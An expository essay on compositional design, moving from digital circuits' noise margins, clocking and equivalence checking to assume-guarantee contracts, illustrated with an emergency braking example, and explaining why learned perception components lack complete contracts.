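# Compositional design of systems that mix learned and hand-engineered components

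## How digital circuits are built from separately designed parts

Compositional design is a way of making a complicated system from parts that engineers specify, build and check separately. If every part meets its specification and the engineers connect the parts according to certain rules, they can deduce how the whole system will behave without testing it in every situation it might meet. Digital circuits are the method's main success, and much embedded software (the software inside cars, aircraft and medical devices) also depends on it.

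It is an open question whether the method still works when one of the parts is learned. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a revision of a July 2016 white paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) observed that engineers have theories of compositional design for digital circuits and embedded systems, but none as yet for AI-based systems, which combine learning and non-learning components. They added that nobody systematically understood what engineers can achieve at design time, how the design process can contribute to safe operation at run time, or how design-time and run-time techniques should work together. In a 2022 journal article, the same researchers reported progress on particular cases, such as controllers that learn inside a safety envelope computed beforehand, but they still called for a general theory. For example, they asked when a car becomes more reliable by using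 two learned perception models, one for camera images and one for laser-scanner data, if each model meets its specification under certain assumptions.

### The braking system

The standard example in this literature is automatic emergency braking. The version used here has four parts. A camera photographs the road ahead. A distance estimator uses each image to estimate the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. A braking controller uses that estimate and the car's speed to determine whether to apply the brakes. The fourth part is the vehicle itself, with its brakes, tyres and mass. Slowing the car changes the next image, so the system's output affects its own later input, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Informally, the requirement on the whole system is that the car keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves.

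An engineer can write the controller's braking rule by hand. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car travels another 10 metres first. So a simple controller for that speed brakes when a stationary obstacle is 35 metres away, plus any minimum gap the designers want.

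Engineers can't write the distance estimator this way because nobody knows a rule for converting pixels to metres, so they train it instead. They start with a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. They run it on images for which they know the true distance, compare its estimates with those distances, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, they freeze the numbers and install the network in the car. Such a component is called "learned" because data determined its behaviour, rather than an engineer choosing it line by line.

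### Voltages and noise margins

Circuits are physical objects, and their parts are imprecise too. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) illustrate the problem with an analog circuit, in which a voltage between 0 and 1 volt represents the brightness of a point in a picture. One kind of block copies its input voltage, and another inverts it, turning V into 1 − V. A row of these blocks with an even number of inverters should leave the picture unchanged, but the picture comes out slightly blurred because each block is off by some small amount ε and the errors accumulate. With n blocks, the total error can reach nε. Later blocks can't remove the error, because V + ε is also a valid brightness, belonging to a slightly different picture.

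The distance estimator's output is a signal of this kind. If the obstacle is 35 metres away and the estimator outputs 40, the controller receives a valid distance and cannot detect the error from that value alone. If the error persists, braking begins 5 metres late, and the car in the example above hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

Digital circuits escape the problem by giving up nearly all the information that a voltage could carry. A low range of voltages stands for 0, a high range stands for 1, and between them lies a forbidden zone in which designers may expect no particular behaviour from any part. The gap allows cheap, imprecise components to do the sorting, because none of them has to separate two nearly equal voltages. One weakness remains. A part might output a voltage just inside the range for 0, and a little electrical noise on the wire would push it out. Designers therefore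 hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs. Writing O for output, I for input, L for low and H for high, they choose four thresholds such that

V_OL < V_IL < V_IH < V_OH.

The gaps V_IL − V_OL and V_OH − V_IH are the noise margins, the amounts of noise a wire can pick up without turning a valid output into an invalid input.

Texas Instruments' data sheets for an old and very common family of chips, *54/74 Family SSI Circuits*, give the thresholds for standard transistor-transistor logic (TTL):

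| Bit | Guaranteed output | Accepted input | Noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.4 V | at most 0.8 V | 0.4 V |
| 1 | at least 2.4 V | at least 2.0 V | 0.4 V |

Noise does not build up along a chain of inverters, even if every wire picks up 0.3 volts of it in the worst direction. If the first inverter outputs a 0 at 0.4 volts, 0.7 volts arrive at the second. That is below 0.8, so it counts as a 0, and the second inverter outputs a 1 at 2.4 volts or more. At least 2.1 volts arrive at the third, which is above 2.0 and counts as a 1, so the third inverter outputs at most 0.4 volts again. Because each inverter restores the voltage, the hundredth receives a signal no worse than the second did.

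To restore a signal, a gate must amplify it. As the input rises from 0.8 to 2.0 volts, the output has to change by at least 2.0 volts (from 0.4 to 2.4, or the reverse for an inverter), an average gain of at least 1.67. MIT OpenCourseWare points out that any specification with positive noise margins requires a gain above 1 somewhere in the middle of the input range, and that the gain cannot stay that high over the whole range, so resistors, capacitors and other linear devices are not enough on their own. The protection ends abruptly when noise exceeds the margin. With 0.5 volts of noise, the second inverter would receive 0.9 volts, which is in the forbidden zone, and its output would no longer be guaranteed. Texas Instruments' *TTL Terms and Definitions* defines the minimum high-level input as the least positive voltage at which the company guarantees operation within specification. Designers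 therefore cannot rely on a gate to switch correctly at a lower voltage, although it may do so.

### From one gate to any number

Under the static discipline, as Agarwal and Lang (2007) state it in *Circuits and Electronics*, a digital system whose inputs meet the input thresholds will produce outputs that meet the output thresholds. In the MIT notes, each part's specification also includes a table of the correct output for every combination of input bits (eight rows for three inputs) and an upper bound on the delay before the output settles. A part that meets all these requirements is a combinational device.

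A circuit is a combinational device if it follows three rules. Every part must be a combinational device. Each input of a part must connect to exactly one source, which can be an output of another part, an input of the whole system, or a constant 0 or 1. No path through the circuit may return to a part it has already passed through.

Any circuit an engineer builds by these rules is also a combinational device. Its inputs and outputs are inputs and outputs of some of its parts, so they meet the thresholds. Since no path loops back, the engineer can order the parts so that each comes after the parts that feed it, then work out every internal value from the tables, one part at a time. The delay of the whole circuit is the largest total delay along any path from input to output. This argument holds for any number of parts, and the finished circuit can be used as a single part of a larger one.

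Texas Instruments guarantees these thresholds only for a supply between 4.75 and 5.25 volts, air between 0 and 70 °C, and a limited load. An output of a 7402 chip, which contains simple two-input gates, can absorb 16 milliamps when low, and each standard input connected to it contributes up to 1.6 milliamps, so one output can drive ten inputs. When high, the output can supply 400 microamps and each input draws up to 40, which also gives a limit of ten. Connecting an eleventh input would violate the specification, although every truth table in the circuit would still be correct.

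Parts can behave strangely outside such limits. Texas Instruments' *Designing With Logic* (1997) describes what happens when a buffer, a gate whose output should equal its input, is powered on with its input held high. The output rises with the supply voltage until about 0.7 volts, then drops to a low level and rises again only when the supply reaches roughly three times that value. To predict this, an engineer needs detailed knowledge of the transistors inside the chip, knowledge that the specification was meant to make unnecessary.

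### The clock

Thresholds fix the meaning of a voltage once it has stopped changing. Until then, many values in the circuit can be wrong. When an adder's inputs change, the carries ripple from one digit to the next, and the sum is wrong for a while. In the stopwatch circuit shown in the University of Washington slides *Synchronous Timing Constraints* (2026), the adder's output passes through a wrong value after each tick, but the register it feeds always captures the right one.

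A register copies its input to its output at each clock tick and holds that value until the next. In the single-clock discipline that MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) teaches, all registers share one periodic clock, and blocks of combinational logic without loops connect them. Any feedback must pass through a register. For registers to capture the right values, the clock period must be at least the sum of the time a register needs to output its new value, the time the logic needs to settle, and the setup time, during which the next register's input must already be stable.

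T_clock ≥ t_register + t_logic + t_setup

Suppose five 7402 gates lie in series between two registers. Each gate has a maximum delay of 15 nanoseconds, so the logic needs 75. If the register takes 25 nanoseconds and the setup time is 20, the total is 120 nanoseconds, which fits within the 125-nanosecond period of an 8 MHz clock. Adding a sixth gate raises the total to 135, and the circuit fails the check. The designer can then slow the clock to 7.4 MHz or less, or put another register in the middle of the logic. The register's input must also stay stable for a short hold time after the clock tick, so a path can also be too fast, and slowing the clock does not fix that.

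The clock lets the designer of one block ignore temporary false values inside neighbouring blocks, much as the thresholds let the designer ignore small variations in voltage. The designer still needs to know the neighbouring blocks' delays.

Signals from outside the clocked system do not obey this discipline. A pulse from a wheel-speed sensor can arrive at any moment, including the moment of the tick, and the register may then hover between 0 and 1 for an indefinite time. University of Washington's *Sequential Logic* gives the mean time between such failures as

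MTBF = exp(t_r/τ) / (T_0 · f · a)

where t_r is the spare time in the clock period (the 5 nanoseconds of the example), f the clock frequency, a the number of outside changes per second, and T_0 and τ two constants that depend on the electrical characteristics of the register. Here the circuit designer has only a probabilistic guarantee, though an unusually comfortable one. Each additional τ of waiting multiplies the mean time between failures by about 2.7, and ten of them multiply it by 22,000.

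### Cell libraries

These sums require known delays. Sifakis (2015), in *System Design Automation*, notes that chip fabricators generally provide libraries of component types for their production processes, with models that fit the standard simulation tools. Designers can compose a large circuit from these models and validate it before manufacturing. Each library entry, usually called a cell, records what the part computes, how much it loads the parts that drive it, and its delay.

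The data sheet of the 7402 is an early counterpart of such an entry. Its voltage limits hold over the whole operating range of supply voltage and temperature, but its delay of 15 nanoseconds is specified for a 5-volt supply, air at 25 °C and one particular test load. A careful designer therefore adds an allowance for a hot day or a long wire. Libraries for modern chips tabulate delays for many loads and several combinations of voltage and temperature.

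The entries in a data sheet are empirical generalisations rather than proven facts. Texas Instruments states in *Designing With Logic* that it does not measure many of the values when it tests the circuits, and bases them instead on typical values, established by experiment, that apply to the majority of devices of the same type. The deduction from parts to whole is exact, but it starts from these generalisations. They are reliable because a gate is a simple object with few inputs, and the fabricator makes it repeatedly by the same process.

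Unlike physical chips, all copies of a trained network are identical, so there is no manufacturing variation to measure. The uncertainty comes from the variety of inputs. A test bench can try all four input combinations of a 7402 gate, but a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, which have too many possible combinations to test.

### Equivalence checking

Designers describe a modern chip at the register-transfer level rather than drawing it gate by gate. The description specifies what each register should hold after the next clock tick, given the current values of all registers and inputs. A synthesis program translates this description into cells from the library, and other programs then place the cells on the silicon and route the wires. Any of these steps could introduce an error. Seshia and colleagues cite this flow as an example of engineers interleaving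 verification with synthesis. Equivalence checking is one way to do this.

The usual procedure first matches the registers in the two descriptions. Only combinational logic remains between the registers, so each register has two functions that should agree, one from the designer's text and one from the gates. The tool connects their outputs to an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. It then passes the result to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for input values that make a logical formula true. If the solver proves that no input produces a 1, the two functions agree on every input. Otherwise it returns an input on which they differ.

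A selector should output a when s is 1 and b when s is 0, which as a formula is (s and a) or (not s and b). If a faulty translation drops the inverter on s, the gates compute (s and a) or (s and b) instead. The solver might then return s = 0, a = 0, b = 1, for which the designer's text gives 1 and the gates give 0. A person could check all eight cases of this three-input circuit by hand. A block that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ cases, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the solver must use the structure of the formula to rule out huge groups of cases at once. No known method does this quickly for every formula, and large multipliers are notoriously hard.

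The check shows that the gates match the designer's text, but not whether the text describes what the customer needed. It also requires such a text to exist. The closest equivalent for the distance estimator is a collection of images with their true distances, which specifies the right answer only for those images.

### Sifakis's four principles

Joseph Sifakis, who received the Turing Award in 2007 for his work on automatic verification, attributes the success of automated chip design to four interrelated principles. He states them for the design process as a whole, not at the level of voltages and timing, but each has a counterpart among the devices described above.

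Separation of concerns divides design into steps that each deal with one aspect and, in particular, keeps a circuit's function apart from its implementation. The clock makes this practical, since one engineer can reason about the values at each tick while another checks that the logic settles in time. Component-based design builds complex systems from standard parts with known models, and the cell library supplies those parts. Semantic coherency, in Sifakis's sense, means that the descriptions used at successive steps have precise meanings that map onto one another, so engineers can trace how a choice at one step affects the design's properties at later ones. Equivalence checking tests one such mapping, between the register-transfer description and the gates. The last principle, correctness by construction, is that designers can guarantee essential properties incrementally as they build.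 The noise margins and wiring rules provide this guarantee for digital behaviour, so engineers who follow them get a combinational device without having to verify the voltages afterwards.

Sifakis set out the principles to ask how far they extend to systems that mix hardware and software, and his answer is guarded, for reasons unrelated to machine learning. A hardware engineer works with a few types of component, such as memories, buses and multiplexers, whereas a system designer has to combine parts that differ in kind and in how they synchronise. He is sceptical about what assume-guarantee reasoning, the general form of the static discipline's if-then rule, has achieved for such systems, and he expects that system design will never be as automated as chip design.

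Without the electronics, the deduction from parts to whole needs the following premises:

1. Each part has a specification that settles, for every valid input, which outputs are correct.
2. Engineers can say in advance which inputs are valid, and the parts upstream deliver only those.
3. Small errors die out at each part instead of adding up.
4. Parts affect one another only through the connections in the design, and feedback passes only through points where the designers control the timing.
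5. The figures in a specification hold for the part as built, under the conditions in which it will work.
6. There is an exact description of each part against which engineers can check every later version of it.
7. The requirement on the whole concerns signals that the specifications of the parts mention.

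## Assume-guarantee contracts and their limits in embedded systems

A contract extends the static discipline, the if-then rule for gates, to any component, such as a brake, a program or a camera. It consists of an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G that the component meets when A holds. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) traces this style of reasoning to object-oriented programming in the late 1980s and to the part-by-part verification of systems from the early 1990s.

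### Satisfaction and refinement

To calculate with contracts, engineers represent components, assumptions and guarantees alike as sets of histories. A history records the value of every variable at every moment, for example the true distance, the reported distance, the speed and the brake command throughout a drive. A component M is the set of histories it allows, and connecting two components leaves only the histories that both allow, M1 ∩ M2. The component M satisfies the contract (A, G) if

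M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every history that M allows and that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee.

Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *A Platform-Based Design Methodology with Contracts and Related Tools*, give the example of an amplifier whose contract assumes an input u between −1 and 1 and guarantees an output y equal to 2u. An amplifier that doubles every input satisfies this contract. So does one that doubles inputs within that range but outputs 2 for any input above it and −2 for any input below it, because the contract doesn't restrict the output for inputs outside the range.

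A contract does not constrain a component when the assumption fails, so engineers can add ¬A, the set of all histories outside A, to the guarantee without changing which components satisfy the contract. A contract with the resulting guarantee, G ∪ ¬A, is in saturated form. For the amplifier, the saturated guarantee is "u lies outside the range from −1 to 1, or y = 2u". The test for satisfying a saturated contract simplifies to M ⊆ G, where G is now the saturated guarantee.

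A contract C′ refines a contract C, both saturated, if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

A contract C′ that refines C assumes no more and guarantees no less, so any component that satisfies C′ can be used wherever the design calls for C. Suppose a designer needs an amplifier whose output stays between −1 and 1 for inputs between −½ and ½. The doubling contract, which guarantees y = 2u, refines this one. Comparing the guarantees without saturation would wrongly reject the refinement, because y = 2u gives an output of 1.4 at an input of 0.7, which exceeds the limit of 1. The saturated form of the designer's contract allows any output at 0.7, because that input is outside the range the contract covers.

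### Composition

When two components satisfy saturated contracts C1 and C2, both guarantees hold, so the pair guarantees G = G1 ∩ G2. The joint assumption takes more work, because each component is part of the other's surroundings and may supply some of what the other assumes. Whatever engineers assume about the rest of the world must yield A1 when combined with G2, and A2 when combined with G1:

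A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 and A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2.

The first condition is the same as A ⊆ A1 ∪ ¬G2, and the second is the same as A ⊆ A2 ∪ ¬G1. The least demanding assumption is the largest set that meets both, which is the intersection of the two right-hand sides. In a saturated contract ¬G1 lies inside A1 and ¬G2 lies inside A2, so the intersection simplifies to

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2).

The second term contains the histories in which one of the components breaks its own guarantee. These histories belong in A because the environment is not responsible for them.

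Nuzzo and colleagues connect the amplifier's input to a component that takes an angle θ and outputs 2 sin θ. This component accepts any angle, but the amplifier assumes an input between −1 and 1. Since the environment controls only θ, the amplifier's assumption becomes a condition on the environment. The pair works as specified only if |sin θ| ≤ ½, that is, if θ is within 30° of a multiple of 180°.

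### Why suppliers can work apart

Two contracts are compatible if at least one environment meets their joint assumption. Suppose C1 and C2 are compatible, C1′ refines C1, and C2′ refines C2. Then C1′ and C2′ are also compatible, and their composition refines the composition of C1 and C2. Benveniste and colleagues call this property independent implementability.

Let components M1 and M2 satisfy the saturated contracts C1 and C2, with assumptions A1 and A2 and guarantees G1 and G2. Then M1 ⊆ G1 and M2 ⊆ G2, so M1 ∩ M2 ⊆ G1 ∩ G2, and the connected pair gives the joint guarantee. If an environment E meets the joint assumption A, then E ∩ M2 ⊆ A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1, so the environment and the second component together provide what the first component assumes. The same argument holds with the roles exchanged. The proof uses only the fact that each component satisfies its contract.

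A carmaker can therefore buy a distance estimator from one company and brakes from another. Before either part is built, the carmaker checks that the composition of their contracts refines the requirement on the whole car. Each company can then work without seeing the other's design, and can divide its own contract among subcontractors in the same way. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes contracts as the technical counterpart of a supply chain's legal agreements, because the integrator knows in advance that the finished system will meet its specification.

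### The braking calculation

In this example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its brakes respond within 0.2 seconds instead of the half second used earlier, and for simplicity the estimator reports the distance continuously. The carmaker writes one contract for each part and one for the whole.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
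| Vehicle and brakes | Dry road, speed at most 20 m/s | Braking at 8 m/s² or more, at most 0.2 s after the command | 25 m to stop, 4 m for the delay |
| Distance estimator | Daylight, clean lens, stationary obstacle | Reported distance within 3 m of the true one | 3 m |
| Controller | Continuous distance reports | Full braking from a reported 34 m at the latest, held until the car stops | None |
| Whole system | All the outside conditions above, obstacle at least 31 m away when it comes into view | Final gap of at least 2 m | 2 m |

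The controller's threshold is the sum of the last column:

25 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 34 metres.

Thirty-four metres is enough. When the obstacle is truly 31 metres away, the estimator reports at most 34, so the controller has commanded braking by then. The car covers at most 4 metres before the brakes engage and at most 25 while they act, which leaves at least 2 metres.

If the brake supplier delivers brakes that achieve 9 metres per second squared, the new contract refines the old one. The stopping distance falls to 22.2 metres and the final gap grows to at least 4.8 metres, without any change from the other suppliers. The carmaker could instead accept a less accurate estimator, with an error of up to 5.7 metres, and keep the threshold at 34 metres.

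Now suppose that the estimator reports 10 metres too much. When it reports 34, the obstacle is 24 metres away. The car travels 4 metres during the delay and has 20 left, but it needs 25, so it hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. The brakes and the controller have both satisfied their contracts. The conclusion about the whole car is lost all the same, because the deduction used the 3-metre bound. (An error of 5 metres would have brought the car to a halt touching the obstacle.)

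The braking system is a closed loop, so reasoning about it can become circular. The estimator's accuracy may depend on the distance, which depends on the braking, which depends on the estimator. The order of events prevents this circularity here. The argument relies on the estimator only until braking begins, and up to that moment the obstacle is at least 31 metres away. The controller then keeps braking whatever the estimator reports. Loops without such an order can leave a system's behaviour undetermined. Nuzzo and colleagues connect a component that squares its input to one that passes on any input of zero or more, and feed the result back. The two contracts are compatible, but both 0 and 1 satisfy the loop, and the contracts don't determine which value will occur.

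A controller that always braked would also satisfy its contract in the table, so the carmaker would add a second contract, for instance that the controller must not brake fully while the reported distance exceeds 40 metres. Engineers combine such contracts by conjunction, which yields (A1 ∪ A2, G1 ∩ G2) for saturated contracts. Each guarantee then applies whenever its own assumption holds. Benveniste and colleagues admit that conjunction is inadequate in practice when the two contracts concern different variables, because it accepts too many environments. Incer Romeo's thesis adds an operation called merging, which requires both assumptions and both guarantees to hold.

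### Horizontal and vertical contracts

The table describes all the parts at the same level of detail. *Taming Dr. Frankenstein* (Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Damm and Passerone, 2012) calls contracts of this kind horizontal, meaning that they state when elements fit together correctly. Vertical contracts state when a detailed description is consistent with a more abstract one, and when the model of an available component faithfully represents the actual part.

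In an example from Nuzzo and colleagues, an abstract contract requires an electrical load to be "powered" within three time steps of length T. In the detailed contract, the load's voltage rises towards its final value along the curve 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how slowly the load responds. To compare the contracts, the engineer needs a translation between them, and here "powered" means reaching two thirds of the final voltage. The detailed contract refines the abstract one exactly when τ < 3T/ln 3.

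The same calculation applies to the brakes. The carmaker's contract treats them as fully on within 0.2 seconds, but real deceleration builds up gradually. If it rises towards 9 metres per second squared along the same kind of curve, it reaches 8 metres per second squared within 0.2 seconds only if τ is at most 0.2/ln 9, or about 0.09 seconds. The brake engineer can use that limit without the controller's designer needing to know it.

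*A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to robots with several layers of control. The top layer decides which regions to visit, using a model with finitely many states. The middle layer plans a path in discrete time steps, and the bottom layer drives the motors, whose motion follows differential equations. The layers are connected by translations such as sampling, which reduces a continuous path to its positions at regular intervals. Many continuous paths have the same samples, so translating back gives the set of all paths that stay within one tolerance of the samples and within another of the straight lines between them. If every layer satisfies its contract, the whole robot meets the original specification.

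These proofs relate one description to another. Engineers must measure an actual car's brakes to learn whether they respond as quickly as the curve predicts, as with the figures in Texas Instruments' data sheets.

### What Pacti computes

Applying the composition formula repeatedly produces long expressions full of internal variables. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela et al., 2023) presents a tool that eliminates these variables. Users write assumptions as lists of conditions on a component's inputs, and guarantees as lists of conditions on its inputs and outputs. The tool then returns a contract that mentions only the inputs and outputs of the combined system. This contract may be less precise than the exact composite contract, but any system that meets the exact contract also meets the simpler one.

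In one example, the first buffer assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. The second buffer assumes that o is at most 1 and guarantees that its output o′ is at most o. Pacti computes a contract for the pair that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i.

Pacti can also compute the contract for a missing part from the contracts for the whole system and the existing part, an operation called the quotient. Suppose the system must guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1 for inputs up to 1, and the existing part guarantees o ≤ 2i for inputs up to 2. The missing part may then assume o ≤ 2 and must guarantee o′ ≤ o + 1. In their 2015 overview, Benveniste and colleagues stated that assume-guarantee contracts had no quotient. Incer Romeo's thesis later supplied a formula for it and brought the number of known operations on these contracts from three to eight. In the braking example,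 a carmaker who had already chosen the controller, the brakes and the 2-metre gap could use the quotient to find that the reported distance may exceed the true distance by at most 3 metres.

Incer and colleagues applied the quotient to a car that must stop for pedestrians at a crossing, with contracts that bound probabilities instead of distances. From the requirement on the car and the contract of its controller, the tool Pacti derived how often the detector must recognise a pedestrian: about 96% of the time at a distance of 1 unit, 71% at 5 and 60% beyond 7. The required detection rate falls partly because they also relaxed the requirement on the whole car with distance, from an 89% probability of safe behaviour at 1 unit to zero at 10.

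The first kind of condition that Pacti supports is the linear inequality. Linear inequalities can express the braking sum at a fixed speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a contract covering all speeds would need an approximation. Pacti also rejects a pair of components that feed each other if the assumptions of both depend on those connections, as they often do in closed loops.

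### Premises that embedded systems had already lost

The following difficulties, none of which involves a learned component, arise when engineers extend the method from circuits to cars and aircraft, where hardware, software and machinery work together.

The parts of a circuit with a single clock all advance in the same steps, but a car combines brake fluid, described by differential equations, with a processor that follows a clock and programs that wait for messages or for one another. Sifakis lists semaphores, broadcasts, method calls, and rendezvous (in which each party waits until the other is ready) among the ways engineers coordinate such parts. He points out that most theories of composition offer only one way to connect components, so designers have to add components to imitate the others. The contract algebra does not depend on the kind of component, because a set of histories can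 describe a valve as well as a program. But engineers can intersect two sets of histories only after expressing them in the same variables and on the same time scale, which requires translations like those in vertical contracts.

Timing is another difficulty. In a model of a program, time can stop while the program waits, but physical time continues. Sifakis notes that a missed deadline in the real system therefore appears in the model as a deadlock, a state from which nothing can proceed. Engineers also cannot determine exactly how long a program will take on a modern processor, because that depends on what is in its fast memory and how instructions overlap, so they work with upper bounds. The braking calculation avoided this problem by assuming continuous reports. With a camera that takes 20 pictures per second, the controller may notice up to 50 milliseconds late that the obstacle has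 come within range. The car travels another metre in that time, so the threshold has to rise to 35 metres.

Upper bounds on running time are not enough, because a part that finishes early can make a system miss a deadline. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. For example, suppose a processor always finishes one task before starting the most urgent task waiting. It begins by decoding an image, which takes at most 10 milliseconds, while a low-urgency logging task that takes 15 milliseconds waits. A braking task arrives at 8 milliseconds, needs 5 and must finish by 20. If decoding takes the full 10 milliseconds, the braking task runs next and finishes at 15. If decoding takes only 7, the braking task has not yet arrived, so the processor runs the logging task until 22, and the braking task finishes at 27, after its deadline.

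This example is consistent with independent implementability, even though the faster decoder satisfies its contract. A contract that guarantees decoding in at most 10 milliseconds allows 7, so a valid deduction would have had to cover that case. The mistake was to check only the slowest case and infer the rest. Sifakis observes that builders can usually reason this way because stronger materials make a stronger building, but the inference is unsound for computer systems. The decoder and the braking task also affect each other through a shared processor, although no wire in the design connects them.

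Separately correct solutions can interfere in the same way. Sifakis asks whether designers can combine a mechanism that gives one task at a time exclusive use of a resource with a policy that schedules tasks by urgency. Suppose a logging task has exclusive use of the line to the brakes when an urgent braking task needs it. The braking task must wait. If a task of medium urgency then interrupts the logging task, the braking task waits for both, even though the mechanism and the policy have each worked as specified. Sifakis cites a method that computes a combined design when each solution enforces a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. He adds that designers still lack the theory to build whole systems this way.

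Replacing an abstract description with a more detailed one carries a similar risk. Designers often describe two components as performing an action jointly, and later implement it as an exchange of messages (start, receive, acknowledge, complete). The replacement behaves like the original when there is a single joint action. Sifakis shows that if two such actions compete for the same component, starting one of them can deadlock the whole system, even though the original description had no deadlock.

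### How much contracts have achieved

Sifakis judged in 2015 that attempts to apply assume-guarantee techniques to systems built from components had "failed to make any significant breakthrough". He cited *Breaking up is hard to do* (Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008), an evaluation of automated assume-guarantee reasoning. The number of states that a verification program must examine grows exponentially with the number of components, so the technique was meant to save a great deal of work by analysing smaller subsystems one at a time.

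In practice, much of the work in assume-guarantee reasoning went into finding the right assumptions. *You assume, we guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) reported that the method offered no "instant solutions" on large problems and that its success depended on constructing suitable abstract models of the surrounding parts. A later thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, explains that writing assumptions by hand was so difficult that it had limited evaluation of the method. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) automated this step with an algorithm that starts from a rough assumption and corrects it whenever the verifier finds a counterexample.

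*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) presents contracts as a rigorous framework for verifying, refining and even automatically constructing designs. Its examples include the requirements for a parking garage and timing contracts for AUTOSAR, a software standard in the car industry. Nuzzo and colleagues apply contracts to an aircraft's electric power system. They argue that informal requirements, which nobody can check mathematically, lead to expensive redesigns and delays, and that contracts let engineers detect contradictions before building anything.

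The two sides disagree less than their wording makes it seem. Sifakis was judging a technique for proving properties of a given system with less work, whereas Benveniste, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and their colleagues were mainly proposing a way to organise design among many teams and suppliers. Sifakis also wanted designers to establish correctness as they build, and he cited contract-based work by Nuzzo and colleagues when distinguishing correctness within a design step from correctness between steps.

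Even advocates of contracts report limited progress. Nuzzo and colleagues described the adoption of contracts for systems that combine computing with physical processes as "still in its infancy", and in 2023 Incer and colleagues still saw less progress on algorithms that scale than on theory. The deduction is sound, and examples from aircraft power to car software show that engineers can apply it to realistic designs. These examples do not show that it has made complex systems cheaper or safer to build across an industry. Justifying the assumptions also remains difficult. In the braking example the arithmetic is simple, but engineers still have to establish in which conditions the estimator's error stays below 3 metres, and they cannot do that with the algebra.

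## Why a learned component has no complete contract

The braking calculation relied on a contract for the distance estimator. The contract assumes daylight, a clean lens and a stationary obstacle, and guarantees that the reported distance is within 3 metres of the true one. A complete contract needs an assumption that covers the situations in which the component will work and a guarantee that specifies which outputs are acceptable in each. Engineers also need evidence that the component as built satisfies the contract. Brakes and logic gates have contracts that come close to complete, but learned perception components do not. Engineers can still prove some narrower statements about these components.

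### The missing specification

The estimator's guarantee is at least easy to state, because distance is a physical quantity measurable with a tape. Many perception tasks have no such quantity. A braking system may also have to tell pedestrians from other things, and no formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. Designers would have to decide whether to count a person on a scooter, a person behind a shop window and a life-size photograph of a person displayed on a bus. Seshia and colleagues ask how such a module could be specified, and they leave open even which language would suit the specification.

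In practice, labelled data take the place of a specification. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024), in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that engineers typically train networks on labelled data without any formal requirements. If a training set of a million images is written as a contract, the assumption is "the input is one of these images" and the guarantee is "the output matches its label". A lookup table that stores the million labels and reports 100 metres for every other image satisfies this contract. A real car using this table would almost never brake, because a new photograph almost never matches a stored one pixel for pixel.

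Engineers expect a trained network to do better than the table, and they test it on images they kept out of the training set. Those tests are good evidence, but they cover only finitely many images. For any image outside both sets, some function fits all the labels in both sets and gives a wrong answer on that image.

Every implementation of a perception module has this gap, with or without deep learning, as the same researchers pointed out five years after the white paper. An engineer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would also have no definition of a pedestrian to check the program against. Learning now lets engineers build a useful detector without that definition. Hand-written code at least gives reviewers intermediate steps with an intended meaning, such as finding edges and comparing an outline with a human shape, whereas the millions of adjustable numbers in a network have no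 intended meanings.

Even the distance guarantee is hard to check, because it compares the output with the true distance, which is not one of the estimator's inputs. To prove that the estimator satisfies its contract, an engineer would need the network's formula and a description of how roads, weather and obstacles produce images.

### The open interface

A gate's assumption covers the voltages on a few named wires, plus supply, load and temperature, whereas the estimator's assumption is about a road that the camera captures only in part.

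A car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres takes up the same share of the picture's width as a truck 2.4 metres wide at 40 metres. If the two images also matched in every other respect, any component would have to report the same distance for both, and would be wrong by at least 5 metres for one of them. In general, if two situations whose true distances differ by d produce the same image, no component that works from single images can guarantee an error below d/2. A 3-metre guarantee therefore needs an assumption that rules out such pairs, for instance that the camera can see where the obstacle's wheels touch the road. Camera noise adds to the problem, because two situations can then produce identical images even if their images would differ slightly without noise.

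Engineers can write down such a condition only if they have thought of it. Seshia and colleagues note that for an autonomous car in rush-hour city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model of the surroundings should contain. The estimator's contract leaves out low sun, smoke, wet asphalt that reflects headlights, and the obstacle's colour.

These omissions can make the contract false, not just vague. A variable that the assumption doesn't mention may take any value, so the contract requires 3-metre accuracy even when the sun shines into the lens. If every listed condition holds but the estimator is 10 metres off in low sun, the contract is false.

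One cautious approach is to assume almost nothing about the environment. People who verify device drivers often model the environment as a process that may do anything within a few stated constraints, even things that never happen. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to fail for traffic because it would produce too many false alarms. If the model lets other cars do whatever is physically possible, one of them can always swerve into the controlled car's path, and no controller passes verification. A stricter assumption removes the false alarms but leaves real situations outside the contract.

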